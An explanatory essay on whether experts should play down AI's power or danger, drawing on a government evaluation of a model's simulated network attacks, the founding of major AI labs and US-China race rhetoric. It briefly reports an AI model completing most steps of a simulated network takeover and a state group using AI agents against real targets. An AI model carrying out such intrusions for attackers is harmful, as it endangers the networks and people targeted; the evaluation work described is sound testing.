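# Understating AI's capabilities and dangers to avoid races and misuse

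## What does it mean to understate AI, and why would an expert do it?

To understate artificial intelligence (AI) is to lead an audience to believe that AI is less capable or less dangerous than the speaker thinks it is. A speaker can do this through false statements, silence or a careful choice of emphasis. A sceptic who sincerely calls AI overrated is not understating it, even if the sceptic is wrong. Some people who expect very powerful AI, and fear it, have concluded that talking about it freely could make matters worse. Vivid claims might draw investors and governments into a race, in which each side has a reason to cut back on safety to be first. They might also give ideas to people who want to do harm. Critics answer that nobody can prepare for something that experts have played down, and that experts who play it down risk their credibility.

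### One test result, told seven ways

One example is the April 2026 test described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a model from the company Anthropic attack a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. Over ten attempts, the model completed 22 steps on average, and it finished the whole attack in three of them. No earlier model had finished it.

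If the evaluators had worried about what this result might set off, they could have handled it in any of the following ways, ordered from most to least candid. The percentages in the sixth row are invented.

| Step | What the evaluator does | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Prints the scores, the test environment, the prompts and the logs of every attack | Candour |
| Result without method | Prints the scores and keeps the logs back | Withholding, though readers still get the right idea of the model's power |
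| Private briefing | Tells ministers and security officials only | Withholding from the public |
| Silence | Tells nobody | Withholding, or deception if people take silence to mean that the test found nothing |
| Stress on weaknesses | Says only that the model failed seven attempts in ten and faced no defenders | Deception by true statements, if the aim is a low estimate |
| Lowered credence | Thinks it 60% likely that the model could take over a small firm's network, and says 20% | Lie |
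| Flat denial | Says that the model cannot attack a network | Lie |

AISI itself stayed near the top. Its post gives the scores, the computing budget and an outline of the simulated network, but no attack logs.

The last two rows are lies on any ordinary account. Carson writes in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that lying requires an insincere statement, one that the speaker believes to be false or does not believe to be true. The lowered credence is the harder of the two to catch, because a credence is the probability that a person privately gives to a claim, and outsiders have little to check it against.

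Deception includes more than lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can do this with a true statement, or without making any statement. Philosophers call a true statement made to imply a falsehood a "palter", and AISI's results could easily be used for one. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. AISI added that this did not necessarily show weakness against such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. Someone who reported the failure without that caveat would mislead people without saying anything false. The impression would also soon have been out of date, since AISI later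 reported that a newer version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in three attempts out of ten.

Emphasizing a model's limits is not deceptive in itself. AISI pointed out that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and readers need both facts to interpret the score. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* went a little further and called the model "less effective" at complex attacks, while also passing on AISI's own account of the test. Emphasis becomes understating when a speaker picks facts so that listeners end up with a lower estimate than his own.

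Philosophers disagree about whether silence can be deception. Some say it is deceptive to let a person go on without a true belief. Others reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, that such a person is ignorant rather than mistaken, and so has not been deceived. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* takes a middle position that fits AI testing well: withholding information becomes deception when the uninformed person "is misled into drawing a false conclusion". A laboratory that has never published a test result can keep quiet without misleading anyone much. But AISI has tracked these capabilities since 2023 and publishes what it finds, so if it tested a prominent model and published nothing, readers would reasonably conclude that it had found nothing remarkable.

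Recent events suggest that it is hard to confine warnings about AI to private briefings. On 29 March 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune had already obtained an unpublished company blog post about it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, later gave the company's position in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026): "the government has to know about this stuff". Yet weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the main US civilian cyber-defence agency had no access to the model, while some other agencies were using it. Claims made in private briefings can also lose their context when repeated. In June, Senator Mark Warner said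 a general had told him in a briefing that Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The general was describing an authorised drill, and IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* traces how the claim spread online without that context.

### Claims about power and claims about danger

A capability claim is about what an AI system can do or soon will do, such as "The model completed 22 of 32 steps." A danger claim is about the harm that AI could cause, such as "Criminals will use models like this to shut down hospitals." This second claim depends on extra premises: that criminals will get such a model, that hospitals are poorly defended, and that the criminals could not already do as much without it.

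People can accept that an AI model is capable but doubt that it is dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, spoke to researchers who were unsure how much the new models raised the odds of disaster, because smaller models that anyone can download might already do much of the same work. The security firm AISLE had found that such models could detect several of the software flaws in Anthropic's announcement. AISLE's test was easier, though, because its researchers gave the models the sections of code they already knew contained the bugs. Anthropic says Mythos searched whole codebases and then built working attacks.

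In speech, the two kinds of claim are hard to separate because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important", as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). Anthropic's unpublished post described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", which could serve equally well as a warning or an advertisement. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, took it as an advertisement. As a competitor, he is not a neutral judge of Anthropic's motives, but some independent analysts voiced the same suspicion to Nolan.

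Karnofsky separates the general message that AI is dangerous from the message that AI could harm the people who build it. Someone who hears the first may decide to build it before others do. The second is a reason to go slowly and cooperate, because winning the race would not protect the winner. Playing down these two messages therefore has opposite effects. Playing down what AI can do makes winning look less valuable, while playing down the danger to builders removes a reason for caution and leaves winning as attractive as before. An expert could sensibly do one and not the other.

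### How talk could feed a race

Karnofsky tells a story about persuading a friend to take the risks of AI seriously. The friend will not care about the risks until he believes that AI could be very powerful, so the conversation starts there. But the power is easier to grasp than the risk, so the friend takes in only the power and sets out to help his own side build powerful AI as fast as possible. In Karnofsky's terms, he has picked the competition frame (who builds powerful AI first?) over the caution frame (could a rush ruin things for everyone?).

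For this to happen on the scale of an industry, four links have to hold.

1. **Talk leads to belief in a large prize.** Listeners have to believe the expert, and they must not have been about to reach the same belief anyway from products they can try or from rivals' announcements.
2. **Belief leads to investment or a state programme.** The listeners need money or authority. They also have to think that they can win, and that trying to win beats both staying out and agreeing with others to go slowly. Karnofsky worries most about national-security officials, whose culture he sees as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries.
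3. **Investment leads to haste.** The new money has to buy speed or create new competitors. It could also go into safety research, or give one developer so long a lead that it can afford to wait.
4. **Haste leads to less safety.** Precautions have to cost time that a competitor feels unable to spare, and the skipped precautions have to be ones that would have prevented harm.

Karnofsky writes that he has seen something like his story happen in "multiple significant instances", but he gives no examples, so readers cannot check the claim.

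The probabilities of the four links multiply. If each had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold one time in sixteen, which is a large risk to someone who expects it to end in human extinction. But an expert's silence affects only the first link, so it prevents little if her listeners would have come to the same belief without her, however frightening the rest of the chain is.

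### How talk could help an attacker

The other reason is to avoid misuse. It rests on the idea of an information hazard, a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's typology of such hazards includes the attention hazard, in which merely drawing attention to a known possibility leads someone to pursue it. This argument involves fewer steps than the one about races.

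1. **Talk leads to a malicious actor's notice.** The actor has to come across the claim and must not have had the idea already. A single listener is enough here, where the race needs listeners with large budgets.
2. **Notice leads to an attempt.** The actor has to want the harm, get hold of a suitable system and expect it to work better than his present methods.
3. **The attempt leads to harm.** The system has to perform in that actor's hands, and the target's defences have to fail.

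In cybersecurity, the first link already looked weak by the spring of 2026, at least for the most skilled attackers. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents against roughly 30 targets, with the AI handling 80–90% of the tactical work. Such a group did not need an expert to point out that AI could be used this way, though less skilled criminals might have.

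Anthropic announced the capability publicly but gave the Mythos model only to a handpicked group of companies, pending safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Restricting access stops attackers only until they can find a comparable model elsewhere, and Charlie Eriksen of the firm Aikido Security told Nolan that it was "naive" to assume others could not soon replicate the results. By 9 June, Anthropic had itself released a model of this class to the public, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

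The third link depends heavily on the target. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Public warnings can also weaken this link, because defenders hear them too. Anyone who argues for silence to prevent misuse must believe that attackers would gain more from the warnings than defenders would.

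Avoiding a race and avoiding misuse require withholding different information. An investor needs only the model's overall score on a simulated attack, not how it got through step 19, while an attacker has much more use for the logs. Publishing the score without the method therefore helps limit misuse but does nothing to prevent a race. A private briefing does nearly the opposite, because it keeps the result from criminals but gives it to the officials whose competitive instincts Karnofsky fears.

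### Other motives that sound the same

A listener who hears only that the model failed seven out of ten attempts cannot tell why the speaker chose that fact. The speaker might fear a race or misuse, or might have one of several more common motives.

One reason an expert might understate AI is to counter hype. A researcher who is tired of inflated claims may dwell on AI's failures. If she really thinks its capabilities are limited, she isn't understating them. But if she makes them sound more limited than she believes, to offset other people's exaggeration, she commits a fault that the language-technology researcher Samuel Bowman calls "underclaiming".

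An expert might also understate AI's dangers for fear of ridicule. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects advanced AI to be lethal by default. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years. This is one anecdote from an advocate of bluntness, and Soares says he cannot share all the details of such evenings, but it shows people understating a danger for reasons unrelated to races or misuse.

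A closely related motive is the wish to keep influence. In the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Gabe complain that some safety experts privately think progress towards human-level AI would already have stopped in a saner world, but in public are much louder in support of "responsible scaling policies", under which companies continue and promise safeguards along the way. Leahy and Gabe say these experts keep quiet about the rest to seem reasonable to politicians and keep their ties with AI companies, and they call this lying. A commenter objected that it is at most misleading, and that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. By Carson's test the commenter is right that this isn't lying, since nobody in the example has to make an insincere statement. But the experts were still paltering if they chose their public statements to make politicians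 think they were content with the milder policy. A contributor to *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* who had once worked at Leahy's company agreed that unstated beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else, but rejected the accusations of lying and cowardice, and admitted to having more sympathy for people who work with government since moving to Washington.

Companies may also understate AI for commercial reasons. A firm that expects claims of danger to bring regulation has a reason to play down the danger, but no reason to play down the capability it sells. Firms do keep the capabilities of unfinished products secret, usually until launch, but they have ordinary commercial reasons to do so even if they aren't worried about races. In April 2026, for example, an unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI was finishing a model similar to Mythos.

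What a speaker plays down gives some clue to the motive. Someone who fears regulation will play down AI's danger and advertise its power, while someone who fears ridicule will avoid talk of extinction but may discuss test scores freely. An expert who fears a race should keep quiet about AI's power and speak up about the danger to the builders. Karnofsky's account of his earlier series of essays, which argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, roughly fits that last pattern. He chose a title that he expected to excite the wrong people less, discussed the danger from AI with aims of its own before discussing how soon powerful AI might come, and accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them. He could do all this without stating a lower estimate than he held.

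## Did warnings about powerful AI bring in money and new builders?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a founder who took the dangers of AI seriously before the subject was respectable, and all three went on to build AI. They are the obvious cases for testing Karnofsky's story about a friend who hears a warning about AI and then wants to build it.

### What Karnofsky feared

In the story, which Karnofsky published in January 2023, the friend understands AI's power before its danger and so chooses the competition frame over the caution frame. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky writes that people in the caution frame want to discourage governments and investors from "shoveling money into AI research", while people in the competition frame may want to speed up laboratories whose leaders they trust. He is drawn to both frames but expects the competition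 frame to get too much weight by default.

Karnofsky has misgivings about spreading two kinds of message on their own. One is the general claim that powerful AI matters enormously and may come soon. The other is the claim that AI is dangerous, if the speaker says little about how or mentions only risks that are easy to grasp. Vague talk of danger suggests that AI is powerful. It can also backfire later, because listeners who know only about the obvious problems may see companies fix them and decide that it is safe to develop AI as fast as possible. He recommends explaining more, above all how an AI could come to harm the people who built it.

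He does not think warnings had done net harm by the time he wrote. He imagines that without them, almost nobody would be aware of the risk and no community would be working on it. He grants that this world might have more time before dangerous AI arrives, but still thinks it would be worse off. So he can accept that warnings sped AI up. He disagrees with harsher critics about how much the extra time would have been worth if nobody was using it to prepare.

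If his mechanism explains why these companies exist, their founders should have heard about AI's power and danger, been more impressed by the power than the danger, and decided to build AI as a result.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, told TIME that he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer, and came to think there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. The forecast led him back to university, where he started a doctorate in 2003. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at nearly every kind of mental work.

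Kurzweil is an optimist about technology, so Legg was motivated by a claim about AI's capabilities that was hardly a warning. That fits Karnofsky's worry about messages that only stress how powerful AI will be. But Legg also saw the danger. He has led DeepMind's work on AGI safety, and he made a habit of raising the risks with job applicants, partly to see how they coped with an idea that many people found "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future.

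The case that warnings helped bring in money is stronger for DeepMind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute now called MIRI, was among the first people to argue that superintelligent AI would be a threat. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. This shows that people who worried about AI knew people with money to build it, but not whether the funder had heard the warnings or whether they made him more willing to pay. Some investors supported Yudkowsky's work without becoming cautious about AI. Peter Thiel provided early funding for Yudkowsky's institute, as the New Statesman (2025) notes, and has since said that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist".

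### OpenAI

The evidence on OpenAI is much richer, because Elon Musk sued the company he had helped to found and the case made hundreds of private messages public. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", and Fortune (2026) reports that he traced OpenAI back to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours his own species. As the plaintiff, Musk had an interest in telling this story, and the court did not settle whether it was true. Michigan Public (2026) explains that the jury found he had sued too late and so never reached the central accusations. Emails from 2015 are better evidence than anyone's testimony in 2026, because their writers did not yet have a lawsuit to win, although OpenAI itself chose some of the emails that were published.

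In an email of 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not", he wrote. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI", with safety as a "first-class requirement". He and Musk had also discussed a letter calling for regulation, which Altman suggested they hold until the project was under way.

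This is a very clear example of the competition frame, but Altman was not like the half-listening friend in Karnofsky's story. Earlier that year he had published two blog posts, which *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces in full. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He explained that a machine would not need to be evil to kill everyone, because it might do so just to get the resources that people use. This was the difficult part of the message, which Karnofsky hoped would make people slow down. Altman thanked Karnofsky for reading drafts of the posts.

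Altman understood the danger well enough to explain it to others, but he still decided to build powerful AI because he also believed that nobody could stop the technology and that Google should not be the first to have it. Musk strongly shared the second belief. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A clearer account of the danger would probably not have changed either man's mind. Someone would have had to persuade them that AI could be slowed down, or that a second builder would make things worse.

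Yudkowsky and Soares write that they spoke to Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed and told them that starting it "seemed foolish and likely to increase danger". The claim appears in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a web page for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is their own account, given long afterwards, but the emails show the founders brushing off a similar objection. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its work openly might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Within the hour, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that the company could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was right for now, for the sake of recruitment, to which Musk replied "Yup".

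On 3 February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) prints the whole tweet, in which Altman adds that Yudkowsky got "many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". The Spectator also reports the phrase about OpenAI.

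Altman is well placed to know why he started his company, so the remark deserves some weight. But it came after Yudkowsky had publicly attacked people like him, and Smoking Robot took it as retaliation. "More than anyone else" is also hard to take literally, because other people invented the methods and wrote the code. In 2015 Altman recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He did not name Yudkowsky then, but he mentioned the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments that Yudkowsky had made popular. The safest reading is that Yudkowsky helped to interest Altman in AGI but did not persuade him about what to do.

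### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, also read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts, and Altman thanked him "especially". Yudkowsky and Soares say that before Amodei joined OpenAI, they advised him against his push to make AI systems ever larger. He went ahead, and that work led towards today's language models.

The senior scientist who formed Anthropic left OpenAI as much because of Altman as because of the technology. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes 2023 press reporting that the scientist and other researchers had asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out. They left when this failed, and the scientist formed Anthropic in 2021. The reporters cited three people familiar with the attempt. This is weaker evidence than the OpenAI emails, and it doesn't establish how much of the quarrel was about safety.

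In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says he talks so much about risk because the risks are all that stands between humanity and a "fundamentally positive future". He thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be. Someone who believes this has reason to build AI and to be careful, so he could do both without confusing power with danger.

These foundings follow a different pattern from Karnofsky's. People who understood the danger decided that whoever was ahead could not be trusted, and started another company. Gregory writes in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter about the podcast *The Last Invention*, that the people most worried about AI safety became the ones speeding towards AGI. He gives an example from 2017, when Musk told a room of US governors that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes" and urged them to regulate it.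 Less than a week earlier, Sutskever had sent Musk a plan for OpenAI that included the line "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage."

### How much of the money can talk explain?

People founded some AI companies partly out of worry about AI, but founding them cost little compared with what was spent later. Musk gave OpenAI less than $45 million while it was a nonprofit, and other donors gave over $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). The $1 billion pledge at its launch was Musk's idea. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to announce $100 million, which Musk thought would sound "hopeless" beside the spending of Google and Facebook.

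That makes roughly $135 million, the money that fear of AI most plausibly explains. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion by May 2026, about six thousand times as much. The comparison is loose because a valuation is what investors think a company is worth, which is more than they have put into it. Still, something other than fear of AI could explain much of the later money.

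One such explanation is that researchers came to believe more computing would produce better AI, which gave them a reason to look for billions whether or not anyone was afraid. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked "key ideas", and that huge clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less. By the summer of 2017 he wanted an overwhelming advantage in hardware. AP quotes him telling jurors about the change: "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer". OpenAI likewise says it came to see that a nonprofit could not attract the capital it needed.

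Suppliers had their own reasons to help. A draft agreement from September 2016 would have given OpenAI $60 million worth of Microsoft's computing for $10 million, and a stated purpose was to speed up AI development on Microsoft's cloud service. Altman claimed in a 2025 essay, quoted by Willison, that the cost of using a given level of AI was falling about tenfold every year and that lower prices led to much more use. He also said the price of a unit of text from OpenAI's main models fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024.

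The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best single piece of evidence that products can start a boom without grand claims about AI's power or danger. Altman introduced it as "an early demo of what's possible" and warned of "a lot of limitations". Brockman later said nobody at the company had been "that enamored by it", and OpenAI had at one point shelved the chatbot to work on other things. ChatGPT signed up a million users in five days. Willison puts the figure at 800 million monthly users three years later.

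DeepMind may have deliberately limited its publicity in the same period. The forum post *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* praises the company for promoting AGI much less after 2016. For example, it says DeepMind could have done more to advertise AlphaStar, its program for playing the video game StarCraft II. The post gives a "very solid chance" that this restraint was intentional, though it offers no inside evidence, and says DeepMind probably lost ground to its competitors as a result. If DeepMind was trying to keep the world calm, this worked only until OpenAI released ChatGPT, which caused excitement despite a modest announcement. Altman has said that he loses sleep over the idea that launching ChatGPT was already "something really bad". The newsletter issue *AI #16* argues that this worry is misplaced unless the mistake was to "get everyone excited about AI".

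Talk about AI's power therefore explains little of what customers spend. Its effect on investors is harder to judge. At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was "profitable on inference", which means running finished models for users, and that it would be a very profitable company if it didn't pay for training new ones. Executives tend to describe their finances favorably in such settings. If he was right, though, customers were covering the cost of the models they could already use, while investors were paying for models that did not yet exist. Because investors can't try those models, claims about how powerful AI will become can still influence their decisions, though they can also extrapolate from how fast earlier models improved.

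Talk of powerful AI probably mattered most at the beginning, when there was nothing to try and few people would fund AGI. The sums it brought in were small, but they funded the laboratory that released ChatGPT. How much difference this made depends on whether someone else would have released something similar at about the same time. Large companies certainly didn't need a warning to invest in AI. An email from Brockman in February 2016, ten weeks after OpenAI's launch, lists what its recruits could earn elsewhere: one researcher was making $800,000 a year at Facebook, and another $165,000 in cash plus $600,000 in stock at Google. Those salaries suggest that the industry already thought AI was worth a lot of money. OpenAI did push salaries up a little. The day after launch, it raised its founding team's pay from $175,000 to $275,000 because Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make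 them "massive counteroffers".

No study has measured how much investment in AI came from warnings, or from any other kind of expert talk. To measure this well, a researcher would want investors' reasons, recorded at the time, and a way to separate the effect of a famous warning from that of a new model released the same month. Estimates of how much people worried about AI have sped up its development, such as the safety researcher Paul Christiano's, rest on personal judgement. The founders' accounts help explain why particular companies exist, but they don't show how much later powerful AI would have arrived without those companies.

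### Were these founders better than the alternative?

People who defend the early warnings reply that somebody was going to build powerful AI, and that ten years ago the likely candidates were financial firms or large technology companies with no interest in the danger. If warnings moved the lead to people who at least understood the risk, they may have done some good even if they made the technology arrive sooner. This argument has some merit. Legg cared about safety from the start, and Altman's early plans for OpenAI required the board's consent before anyone released technology that could endanger humanity, a rule that a trading firm would have been unlikely to adopt.

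But the reply works only if the careful builders replace the careless ones, or at least improve how they behave. Instead, they seem to have added to the number of builders. OpenAI's founders presented it as an alternative to Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), so even a rival with a founder as worried as Legg did not reassure them. Then Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk, who had also left, set up a competitor, xAI. The large companies that the founders had wanted to outrun stayed in the race, Google by keeping DeepMind and Microsoft by becoming OpenAI's close partner.

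In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model that people could run on their own computers and that was about as capable as GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI system. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email, a trial exhibit that Willison reproduces, is a rare statement by the head of an AI company about what influences investors, and it concerns the effect of releasing a product. His words are consistent with either a safety measure or an ordinary attempt to shut out competitors.

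Worry about AI also didn't make the founders easy to trust with it. Axios reports that by 2017, OpenAI's executives feared that Musk "could become a dictator". KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports one employee's testimony that Musk called him a "jackass" when the employee challenged Musk over AI safety. These accusations come from people on the other side of a bitter lawsuit. Even so, anyone arguing that the warnings put AI in better hands has to show how the people who got control of it then behaved, and a founder's opinions from 2015 are weak evidence of that.

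### Is talk of danger just marketing?

A more cynical explanation is that AI companies talk about danger because it sells. Altman made a similar charge when he complained about Anthropic's "fear-based marketing" of Mythos. The strongest evidence for the charge is that such talk can bring commercial benefits. Saying that a product might end the world can make it sound powerful and worth owning. A sense of mission also helps companies hire, as OpenAI's leaders knew in 2015. A few days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. On launch day, with DeepMind's offers on the way, Altman told Musk that the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

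Yet the two men did not mention danger in the opening paragraphs they drafted for that announcement. They promised to benefit humanity as a whole and to spread the technology widely. If OpenAI's founders thought that fear would attract support, they left it out of the passage that Musk expected everyone to read and emphasized their good intentions instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares make two further points against the charge. Researchers with nothing to sell were warning about AI years before these companies existed, and the companies, they say, routinely play the danger down. Their example is Altman, who in 2015 called AI probably the greatest threat to human existence but, by their account, did not mention that threat when he testified to Congress in 2023. He listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects instead. This is evidence against the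 view that executives exaggerate the danger whenever they can. But they could still be using the danger as marketing, because an executive might want to alarm investors, who can fund the company, and reassure Congress, which can regulate it.

Their main answer is that none of this bears on whether AI is dangerous, since a warning can be true or false whether or not anyone profits from it. They are right, but the speaker's motive still matters to listeners who can't judge the arguments and have to take somebody's word. Those listeners should give less weight to an executive's warning and more to warnings from people who gain nothing by them.

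The cynics may not realise it, but in saying that talk of danger works as marketing, they also concede that it draws in money, which is exactly what Karnofsky feared. One critic may think that companies invented the danger to attract investors, while an expert keeps quiet about a danger she believes in so as not to attract them. They disagree about whether AI is dangerous, but both believe that talk of danger attracts investment.

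## Did the same talk push governments to compete?

Karnofsky is most afraid of alerting national-security officials, who, unlike founders, can fund a national programme, cut a rival off from computer chips, or scrap rules that slow their own country's companies down. Since 2017, American officials and their advisers have proposed or done all three in the name of beating China.

But much of the talk those officials heard was about China rather than AI's power or dangers. A person can claim that "China is about to overtake us" without expecting AI to become especially powerful or to harm anyone. If claims like that were the main thing pushing governments to compete, silence from AI experts would have made little difference.

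### Race rhetoric as a hazard

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) treats the story of a race as a danger separate from a race itself. It suggests that either one could give developers an incentive to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) describes how the story could do this without an actual race. Once people see AI research as a fierce competition, they start to see ethical considerations as "impediments", and research groups stop talking to each other.

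They make a modest causal claim. They write about what the rhetoric could do, but also say that it reflects "real shifts in strategy", such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers. Racing talk is therefore partly a result of competition, so finding it just before a competitive policy does not show that the talk caused the policy.

Writing later in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, go further and argue that China is not racing to build AGI at all. They say that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is close, that the leadership has not made it a national target, and that nothing suggests a Chinese Manhattan Project. In their view, the race is between American companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage with the same argument,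 including the point that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win".

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (spring 2026) reports that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the country's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state AGI programme would need. But the article also reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, and that the latest five-year plan mentions exploring "development paths" towards it. Zhipu, however, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

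This is a good case against the claim that Beijing has publicly committed to an AGI race. It is a weaker case against a secret programme, which would not appear in plans or funding rounds. The sources are also not independent, since the Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story a "dangerous fiction" because he fears it could come true. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry from a series of Cambridge essays, that if American officials believe China is racing, they will race, and China may then decide that it has to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. But that claim is about what states do, so talk matters to it only if it leads to actions the other side can see. Chinese officials had been able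 to read American predictions of AGI for years, and if Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, those predictions had not made them join the race by 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence that China isn't racing is therefore also evidence that talk of AGI does not easily start a race abroad.

### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, at a match in China. Two months later, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened America into the space race.

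The dates are consistent with this, but two months is too little time to write a national plan, so the match against Ke Jie almost certainly didn't prompt it, though the earlier match could have. Beijing also had ordinary economic reasons to want AI. Its 2015 Internet+ policy already aimed to spread digital technology through industry, and Transformer describes the later AI+ policy as much the same approach. AlphaGo more plausibly made the plan more ambitious than created the wish for one. Slides from a talk by Ó hÉigeartaigh, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), quote the plan's competitive aim to "build China's first-mover advantage".

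None of this depends on anyone warning about AI. If anything American pushed governments to compete, it was a demonstration. Only DeepMind could have withheld it, by turning down the matches or playing them in private.

The plan's effect on America is easier to trace. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. The defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank soon wrote in a sponsored article that the country stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The chief executives of Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more, and its request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study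 of how people frame AI in the press, found that the Americans who most often described AI as a competition to push others to act came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

In this case, a rival's announcement came first, and people who stood to gain from the alarm passed it on. Altman tried something similar in 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. He told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". So officials don't always believe what AI companies tell them about China.

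### "Situational Awareness" and the call for a Manhattan Project

The essay *Situational Awareness* is the best-known example of an insider saying publicly that AGI is near. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published it in June 2024. He argued that AI would determine which countries held power, that the Chinese Communist Party would come to realize this, and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted America to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

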